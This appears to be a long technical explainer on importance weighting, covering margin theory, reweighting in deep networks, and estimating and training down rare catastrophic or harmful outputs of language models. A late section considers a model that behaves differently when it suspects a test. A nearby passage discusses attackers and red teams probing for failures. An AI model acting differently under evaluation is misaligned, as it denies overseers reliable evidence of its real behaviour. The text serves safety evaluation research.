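In the limit the boundary lies halfway between the points, as far as possible from both, which makes it the maximum-margin separator. Soudry and colleagues had already proved that unweighted training of a linear model on separable data converges to this separator. Their result extends directly to whole-number weights, because a weight of 3 is the same as including the example three times, and copies don't move the separator.

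Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this for any weights between 1/M and M and also worked out the speed. After t steps, the distance between the model's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most of order

(ln m + KL(p*‖w) + M) / (γ* · ln t)

Here γ* is the largest possible margin, and p* describes how much the maximum-margin separator depends on each training example. p* is nonzero only for the examples closest to the boundary. The relative entropy KL(p*‖w) is small when the weights, scaled to sum to 1, are concentrated on those examples, so such weights speed up training without changing the separator it converges to. Convergence is slow whatever the weights are, because ln t grows slowly. In the two-point example, a weight of 256 still has a visible effect at T = 1,000,000.

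If no linear model separates the data, the weights have a lasting effect. Xu and colleagues split such data into a separable part and a remainder. On the remainder, training converges to a finite solution that depends on the weights.

### A bound that includes the margin

Xu and colleagues also proved a generalization bound for networks with K layers. Let γ be any positive margin, measured after scaling the network's parameters to length 1, and let r be the length of the longest input. With high probability, the risk on P is at most

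(1/m) Σ w(xᵢ) · [1 if the margin of example i is below γ, else 0] + r√d2 / (γ · K^((K−1)/2) · √m) + smaller terms

If the network classifies every training example with a margin of at least γ, the sum is zero and the second term dominates. The difference between P and Q multiplies this term by √d2, which is 1.35 for the bank's loan applicants and about 16 for a shift with d2 = 250. The smaller terms contain neither d2 nor M, which seems too optimistic when the bound has to hold with very high probability, since a sample can miss all the heavily weighted inputs.

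The weights in this formula are the true ratios P/Q, whatever weights were in the training loss, so a network trained without weights has the same √d2 in its bound. Training weights can improve the bound only by producing larger margins, particularly on examples where P/Q is large, so that fewer margins fall below γ.

### Does weighting fail in general?

By 2021 there was considerable evidence against reweighting in large networks. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) cites two 2020 papers by Sagawa and colleagues. One found that, without regularization, methods that focus training on the worst-performing groups do no better than unweighted training. The other constructed a dataset on which a weighted linear model provably fails when the mix of groups changes.

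Zhai and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers weights that change during training. In a linear model with squared loss, each training example moves the parameters along its own input xᵢ, and its weight only changes how far. The parameters therefore always equal their starting values plus a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such set of parameters fits all the labels, so training ends there whatever the weights. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits. For neural networks, they proved that the difference between weighted and unweighted training disappears as the layers become wider. The proof relies on very wide networks behaving almost like linear models, which networks used in practice may not do.

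Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the shape of the loss instead. They replace the exponential tail with one that falls off like 1/s^α, where s is the score for the correct class. In the two-point example with α = 1, each score grows in proportion to the cube root of its weight, so the ratio s₊/s₋ settles at w^(1/3) instead of approaching 1. The positive side keeps 72% of the gap for a weight of 16 and 86% for a weight of 256, however long training continues.

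The cube root also explains why their theory leads to much larger weights than usual. They consider two classes that each form a cluster in a very high-dimensional space. The training set has τ times as many majority examples as minority examples, and the test set has equal numbers of each. Because the dimension is so high, the examples are almost at right angles to each other, and each contributes to the model roughly in proportion to its margin. The maximum-margin separator gives every example the same margin, so the majority contributes τ times as much in total. When the imbalance is severe enough, the test error is at least 1/8. To balance the totals with the new loss, each minority example needs τ times the margin and therefore a weight of τ³. For τ = 10, that is 1,000 instead of the importance weight of 10. With such weights, the test error approaches zero in a regime where the maximum-margin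 separator's error does not.

A weight of 1,000 would be a poor choice for estimating the target risk, because the minority class would supply 99% of the total weight even though it makes up only half of P. But here the weight only has to move the boundary, and the best weight for that need not make the estimate unbiased.

The two groups' results are consistent. Zhai and colleagues' results cover squared loss and losses with an exponential tail, and they name the loss of Wang and colleagues as one way to make the effect of weighting last. Some class-dependent losses, such as logit adjustment, add a constant to a class's score. With an exponential tail, this amounts to a weight, so its effect should also disappear in the limit. Dividing the scores by a class-specific number does have a lasting effect. Logit adjustment nevertheless beat class weights in the experiments of Cortes and colleagues,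 which suggests that those networks were still far from the limit.

Wang and colleagues tested their loss on images of cats and dogs at a ratio of 10 to 1, and on a subset of the CelebA photographs in which the smallest of four groups had 33 training examples. The networks fitted all their training data. With importance weights, the new loss was significantly more accurate than cross-entropy on both datasets, by up to 9 percentage points, and larger weights increased the gain. On the cats and dogs, however, an existing loss with class-specific adjustments was 2 points more accurate. That loss had reached only 58.6% with its published settings, and a wider search of settings added 10 points, so tuning mattered more than the difference between the best methods.

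### Early stopping, regularization and subsampling

Early stopping means ending training before the model has fitted all the examples. In the two-point example it corresponds to a small T, where the weights still matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that early stopping made weighting more effective for both losses. When Byrd and Lipton corrected for a change in class frequencies, they found that weighting helped in the early epochs but that the benefit later declined. But Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on realistic datasets in which reweighting methods didn't significantly beat unweighted training even with early stopping.

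L2 regularization penalizes the squared size of the parameters, which keeps the scores from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect of weighting. They found no such effect from dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't limit the size of the parameters. With L2 regularization, however, the effect of a weight depends on the strength of the penalty. In the two-point example, the boundary lies at −ln w/(2θ) if the penalty applies only to the slope θ. For a weight of 256, this is −0.55 if the penalty holds the slope at 5 and −0.14 if it holds it at 20. The theory of importance weighting doesn't determine which penalty is right. The penalty also has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data for weighting to have much effect. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the regularized network's training error is below ε,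 its predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most about √ε.

Subsampling removes examples from the larger class instead of reducing their weight. This changes which points the model has to separate, so it can move the maximum-margin boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that networks trained on an unbalanced set assigned more images to the larger class, and that weighting to counteract the imbalance didn't correct this. Wang and colleagues found that cross-entropy on a subsampled, balanced training set was a strong baseline. For a network that fits all its training data, the rejection sampling of Zadrozny and colleagues may therefore be more useful than weighting, even though it discards examples. Copying examples of the rare class doesn't have this advantage, because it is equivalent to weighting.

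### Fine-tuning language models

Vo and Truong (2025) return to Byrd and Lipton's question under both label shift and covariate shift in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*. Byrd and Lipton's BERT model only chose between two labels, the theorems of Xu, Zhai, Wang and their colleagues concern classifiers and regression, and the 2026 work on averaging powers covers only linear models. None of these studies directly tests the theory on a model that generates text, so applying their results to such a model is an inference.

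Weights should have a lasting effect wherever the training data contain conflicting answers. If the same prompt appears once with answer A, at weight w, and once with answer B, at weight 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of w/(w + 1). A weight of 9 makes it 90%, and further training doesn't change that. This is the non-separable case of Xu and colleagues. If every prompt has a single answer and the model learns all the answers almost perfectly, the margin argument suggests that the effect of the weights will fade. Fine-tuning for three or four epochs may end before then, as it would have with BERT.

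Training loss is a misleading way to check whether weighting changed the model. In the two-point example, the unweighted loss on the heavy point ends up at 1/w of the loss on the other point, even as the boundary moves back to the middle. A fine-tuned model could likewise have a much lower loss on its heavily weighted examples and still make almost the same predictions on new inputs as a model trained without weights. Comparing the two models on held-out examples of the heavily weighted kind would show whether the weights had any effect.

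## Giving rare catastrophic outcomes more weight in safety training

Safety training teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour, usually by fine-tuning it on examples. Minimizing the average loss does little to remove a severe failure if it is rare. With a loss between 0 and 1, a failure that occurs once in a million uses adds at most one millionth to the average, even if it is catastrophic, meaning that a single occurrence in use is unacceptable. One remedy is to give catastrophic outcomes a large weight. The bounds for weighted losses show how much data this would take.

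### A weight of one over the probability

Suppose a model causes a catastrophe with probability p each time someone uses it. A weight of 1/p raises the catastrophe's contribution to the average loss from p to 1. The weighted loss is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its maximum and its second moment, p × (1/p)², are both 1/p, so using the second moment in the bound helps as little as possible, as it did for the bank that lends only to applicants without a credit history.

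Suppose the probability p of a catastrophe is one in a million per use, and the test covers m = 100,000 uses. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 3,900 and Bernstein's gives about 28, while the true value being estimated is 1. The effective sample size is m × p = 0.1, the expected number of catastrophes in the sample.

The probability that the sample contains no catastrophe is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%, and the weighted average is then zero whatever the weight. Most of the remaining samples contain exactly one catastrophe, which makes the weighted average 10, ten times too high. Training has the same problem. Usually the data contain no catastrophe to learn from, and occasionally they contain one with a weight of a million. A large network can memorize that example, and the effect of its weight may then fade with further training.

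A sample without catastrophes still gives an upper limit on p. If p were above ln(1/δ)/m, or 3 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would have been below 5%. But this limit is 30 times the true value, and even the true value is far too high for widely used models. If people will use a model a billion times and the developer wants at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe, p has to be below 10⁻¹¹. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 billion uses without a failure.

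### Learning from simulated catastrophes

Developers can't wait for catastrophes to happen in use, but a judge can often recognize a catastrophic decision in an invented situation, and one formulation of the problem relies on this. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle, such as a team of reviewers, can label any transcript as catastrophic or not, including invented ones. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as failure. The two measures of success are the probability of a catastrophe and the reward compared with that of the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

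The formulation assumes that such a policy exists. If the oracle judged only outcomes, and the environment could produce any outcome, no policy would be safe. The oracle therefore has to judge whether the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it could plausibly face.

With unlimited access to the oracle, one can search all possible situations before each real episode for one in which the current agent causes a catastrophe, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain and search again. This process ends because a competent learner makes only a limited number of such mistakes before it learns to avoid them. The search is difficult because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with their length. Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, often a second model, that looks for situations in which the agent fails. If a fixed adversary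 fails 1,000 times in a row, it probably succeeds in fewer than 0.3% of its attempts, but this bound doesn't cover situations that it never tries.

A simpler version of the problem allows a count of the examples required. A learner must choose one of K policies. Each use of a policy earns a reward between 0 and b, and a catastrophe costs 1/τ, where τ is a small number that expresses how much risk is tolerable. The payoff can therefore be anywhere between −1/τ and b. By Hoeffding's inequality, finding a policy within ε of the best takes a number of trials proportional to

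K · (b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

For b = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the squared factor is about 10¹².

Now suppose the learner has a guess about where each policy fails. The guess is a distribution over inputs that gives every failing input at least 1/a of the probability it has among all of that policy's failures. The learner draws simulated inputs from this distribution, applies importance weights to the catastrophes, and caps the weighted penalty at a(b + ε). The squared factor becomes (b + a(b + ε))², which is 144 for a = 10 and ε = 0.1. If at least one policy is entirely safe, any policy within ε of the best capped payoff is also within ε of the best true payoff.

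Most of the apparent gain from 10¹² to 144 is real, but part of it comes from a weak baseline, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rare the large penalties are. If a policy's average penalty from catastrophes exceeds ε, it must fail with probability above ετ, so about 3/(ετ), or 30 million, ordinary trials have a 95% chance of including a failure. With the guess, any policy that can fail does so on at least one in ten simulated inputs, so 29 trials are enough. The guess reduces the number of trials about a million-fold.

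This requires the guess to cover every kind of failure of every policy, which is a strong condition. The learner must also know the real distribution of inputs, and the simulation must be isolated from the world. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) warns that deliberately inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

### What a proposal distribution gains

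In the terms of importance sampling, the guess is a proposal distribution. Suppose that a share s of the draws from the proposal are failures, and that these failures occur in the same proportions as in real use. Each failure then has the weight p/s, and the estimate of p is the number of failures times p/s, divided by the number of draws. Its relative variance per draw, meaning the variance divided by p², is

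(1 − s)/s

This formula doesn't contain p. The table shows what it implies for a failure with a probability of one in a million.

| Share of draws that are failures | Relative variance per draw | Draws for a standard error of 10% of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (no proposal) | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |

A proposal that produced only failures, in exactly their original proportions, would have zero variance, but calculating its weights would require knowing p already. The proportions need not be exact. If the proposal gives each failing input at least 1/a of its original probability among the failures, as the guess does, no weight on a failure exceeds a × p, and the relative variance is at most a − 1.

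The estimate is too low when the proposal never produces some kind of failure. Suppose that half of the one-in-a-million probability comes from failures the proposal covers well and half from a kind it omits. After 10,000 draws, the estimate is 0.5 in a million, half the true value, with a standard error of about 3%. None of the usual diagnostics reveal the error. The average weight of all the draws, which should be 1, is too low by only 0.0000005.

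Drawing half of the sample from the real distribution would cap the weights at 2 and make the estimate unbiased, but it would hardly help in practice. The missing kind would have a 0.25% chance of appearing in 10,000 draws, and if it did appear, it would raise the estimate to about 200 times the true value.

### Rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested these ideas on language models with one, two and four layers, where they could check the answers. They used eight artificial input distributions in which every token (a word or piece of a word) is drawn independently, and estimated the probability that the model's top choice for the next token is a particular target token. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running the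 model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The estimators could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would usually return zero. The smallest measured probabilities are rough, since a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the top choice only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

Two estimators use importance sampling over inputs. One changes the probability of each input token separately, depending on how much that token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high target score, so it can account for combinations of tokens. Both reweight the results to match the original distribution.

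Two other estimators extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before choosing a token, and don't require an input that triggers the event. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each of n recorded activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs, but the method assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

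Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true probability p and an estimate q. Underestimating by a factor of ten gives a loss of 6.7, overestimating by the same factor gives 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. They therefore passed the estimates through a fitted curve before scoring. Both importance-sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and the simpler extrapolation method was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The separate-token method was best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own work, notes that more advanced sampling methods might have done better still.

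Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in real applications. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the curve fit with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The paper also proposes an estimator that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance of success. The estimator samples activations from a fitted distribution instead of sampling text, so it is only as accurate as the fit.

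When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on its use. For an audit of catastrophic risk, an estimator that errs on the high side may be preferable.

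### Rare harmful answers

The outputs in these experiments are single tokens, which a developer could block. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied whole answers from safety-trained models of one to about fourteen billion parameters. They gave the models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around the training, and a judge model decided whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

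| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate the probability that a target model answers a given request harmfully, Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a proposal model that produces harmful answers more often, then calculated the importance-weighted share that were harmful. Each answer's weight is the target model's probability of producing it divided by the proposal model's. The weights can be calculated exactly because both models assign a probability to every answer they generate. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal model can produce every answer that the target model can. Estimates from 1,000 weighted answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers sampled directly from the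 target model, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The comparison left out requests for which the direct estimate was zero, which is about four fifths of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The direct estimates can't be used to check probabilities much below one in 10,000, so the agreement supports the method in the range where direct sampling is possible but takes a lot of compute. Some of the reported probabilities are far lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹², and relying on those means trusting that the proposal model covers every way the target model might fail.

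The method also estimates how often the judge flags answers, which may differ from how often answers are harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a failure with a probability of one in a million would seem about 100 times as common as it is, and 63% of perfectly safe requests would have at least one flagged answer among 10,000. Olmo-3-7B's low figure suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often, at least on that model's answers.

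Judges can also err in the other direction. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three frontier models graded the same 3,000 chatbot messages for psychological safety. On crisis handling, Gemini flagged 9.7% of the relevant messages as failures and Claude flagged 30.8%.

Angell and colleagues also had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. One rewording raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly. An estimate for one wording therefore poorly predicts the risk when many people make the same request in their own words.

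### Estimating without a proposal

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the proposal model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The original model writes many answers in parallel, which all start with the same weight. At several points during the writing, their method sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in the small groups, drops some in the large ones, and divides each group's total weight equally among the answers now in it.

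Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished answers look ordinary and 10 look promising, meaning they may lead to the rare event. The method resamples each group to 500 answers and continues them, with a weight of 0.00198 on each ordinary answer and 0.00002 on each promising one. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail. It is unbiased even if the grouping is poor, because resampling keeps each group's total weight and picks answers within the group in proportion to their weights. A poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise.

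Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, where the event was a toxic story. For one prompt, about a million direct samples produced only 13 toxic stories, which gives an estimated probability of 12.4 in a million. They then ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run to measure the spread of its estimates. The last column compares each method's precision with that of direct sampling. They report this figure only for their own method, and the values for the two proposal-based methods are calculated with the same formula.

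| Method | Mean estimate, per million | Standard deviation, per million | Samples saved compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 12.4 | 29 | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, with a learned proposal | 13.7 | 43 | 0.47 |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 16.7 | 37 | 0.62 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70 | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, groups by toxicity score | 18.6 | 48 | 0.38 |
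| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 12.9 | 20 | 2.16 |

The best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and the toxicity score later. It saved about half of the samples, far less than the factor of 100,000 that an ideal proposal could save, and the standard deviation of its estimates was still larger than the probability being estimated. Both proposal-based methods were less precise than direct sampling on this prompt, but they returned zero much less often than direct sampling, which would have done so in 84% of runs. With 40 runs, even the best method's mean is uncertain by about 25%, so the differences between the mean estimates are mostly noise.

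On Llama-3.1-8B and three kinds of harmful request, the weighted ensemble's average estimates were 14% to 26% off, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. The true probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%. At 3.8%, direct sampling with the same budget of 1,024 answers would typically have been off by about 16% in a single run, so tests of these methods on larger models have not yet covered events as rare as those the methods are meant for.

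Another experiment shows how a proposal can miss failures. Liu and colleagues tuned the methods to estimate how often a story's toxicity score reaches 5, and both proposal-based methods were within 8% of the reference. They then reused the same samples with a threshold of 3, which made the event more than six times as common. The proposal-based estimates were now about 60% too low. The best weighted-ensemble estimates were within 2%, because the original model had written all the answers. A developer who decides after a test that a milder kind of answer also counts as a failure would face this problem.

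### Training the probability down

One can train a model to lower the estimated probability that it fails. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x, so that the estimate is the average of w(x) f(x) over draws from the proposal. Gradient descent on this average changes the model's behaviour on the inputs where it sometimes fails. Wu and Hilton point out that this amounts to finding such inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training.

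The weights matter less in safety training than in estimation. If the model can learn to avoid every failure without getting worse at anything else, doing so minimizes the loss under any positive weights, and only the search for failures matters. The weights start to matter when avoiding failures makes the model worse at something else, for example if it refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

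Training also makes the proposal out of date. Suppose again that the proposal produces only one of two equally common kinds of failure, and that training removes this kind. The estimated failure probability falls to zero, although the true probability has only halved. A proposal used in training is therefore a poor check on the trained model, much as a model's empirical risk is too low when measured on the sample used to choose it. A fresh proposal is better, though it may miss the same failures if the same people made it.

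The estimators that extrapolate from activations might avoid this, because they don't need a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but it's easy to estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. So far, though, the extrapolation methods have been less accurate than importance sampling.

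Two projects have trained models with heavier weights on rare failures or extra copies of them. Keeman and Keeman fine-tuned an open model to grade chatbot messages on six scales, such as empathy and crisis handling, using data in which serious failures were rare. Oversampling the failures disrupted the model's rankings on the individual scales. Oversampling within strata, which sets the balance separately for different groups of examples, corrected this. The disruption probably occurred because each message has scores on all six scales, so copying a message that fails on one scale changes the mix of scores on all of them.

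The final model agreed better than the original with ratings based on one psychologist's judgments. Agreement on the overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.75 (1 is perfect), but it fell slightly on the scores for advice and boundaries. This comparison covers only the final and original models, so it doesn't show how much the change in sampling contributed.

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, used weights based on severity. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to extract the content of air traffic control instructions. Their loss multiplies each token's error by a weight α and divides by the sum of the weights:

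loss = Σ αᵢ · (cross-entropy on token i) / Σ αᵢ

The weights were based on how 40 controllers rated the severity of different misunderstandings. In the scoring scheme, an aircraft's call sign, its altitude and the runway have a weight of 1, heading 0.8, speed 0.4 and the name of the controller's unit 0.2. The weighted loss narrowed the gap between ordinary accuracy and a score that accounts for consequences, but didn't close it.

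These weights differ by at most a factor of five, which is far from a weight of a million. They lie between 0.2 and 1, so their second moment after scaling to mean 1 is at most 1.8, and the effective sample size is always more than half the total. The errors are also common enough to appear in an ordinary training set, so the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophes that the data don't contain.

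Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make their rare failures easier to predict. They built on a forecasting method that scores how close the model came to failing on each test input. The method fits a straight line to the highest scores on a suitable scale and extends it to the number of inputs expected in use. The forecast is too low if use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They then fine-tuned models to make the forecast accurate. In a game where a language model must not reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly to reduce risk.

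### Where the analogy breaks down

Importance weights correct from one fixed distribution to another, but an attacker chooses inputs after seeing how the model behaves. Suppose the model fails on one in a billion ordinary inputs, and an attacker's inputs have a second moment d2 of a million relative to the ordinary ones. The lemma of Mansour and colleagues then limits the attacker's success rate to √(10⁶ × 10⁻⁹), or about 3%. That limit does not apply to an attacker who has found a single input that always works and can succeed every time by repeating it. The rewordings in the study by Angell and colleagues show that even people who don't intend to attack the model can move far from the tested inputs.

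The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating a red team, a group that searches for failures, as a process that produces inputs at random, and estimating the probability that this process would ever succeed. The estimate is useful even if the red team has found no failures. But it applies only to that red team, and the document notes that users may search with more resources.

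A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test is a harder problem, because its behaviour under test isn't evidence of its behaviour in use. In importance-weighting terms, the inputs that look like real use have no probability under Q, and no weight can make up for missing data. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every input that might occur in use at least a tiny probability. The Alignment Research Center adds that even a model that is very good at recognizing tests will sometimes make a mistake, so its probability of a catastrophe would be higher than a harmless model's. Detecting the difference requires estimating a very small probability, and importance sampling can do this only if the proposal produces inputs that the model mistakes for real use. The definition of a catastrophe also has to be strict enough that a harmless model never meets it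 by accident.

Another problem is that there is no agreed figure for the cost of a catastrophe, whereas the bank in the fraud example could express its costs in dollars. The weight 1/p doesn't provide one, since it only makes the catastrophe's contribution equal to 1 and depends on p, which nobody knows. Suppose one model earns an average reward of 0.90 with a catastrophe probability of one in a million, and another earns 0.89 with one in 100 million. The first is better only if a catastrophe costs less than about 10,000 times the maximum reward. Chang and colleagues avoid claiming too much by describing their weights as relative importance, not as probabilities of an accident.

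Many people would therefore drop the single average and set a separate limit on the probability of a catastrophe. They can argue that an average allows a small benefit to many users to outweigh a small chance of disaster, and that a limit is easier to agree on and test than a penalty. Supporters of the average can reply that any limit implies a penalty, since tightening it always reduces usefulness, and that without a penalty there is no way to decide whether lowering the probability from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹² is worth the effort. When choosing among policies, the two approaches give similar results if an entirely safe policy exists, because a penalty of 1/τ then ensures that the best policy has a catastrophe probability of at most b × τ, where b is the largest possible reward. They differ more when no policy is entirely safe, because a limit may then rule out every policy, while optimizing the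 average always picks one.
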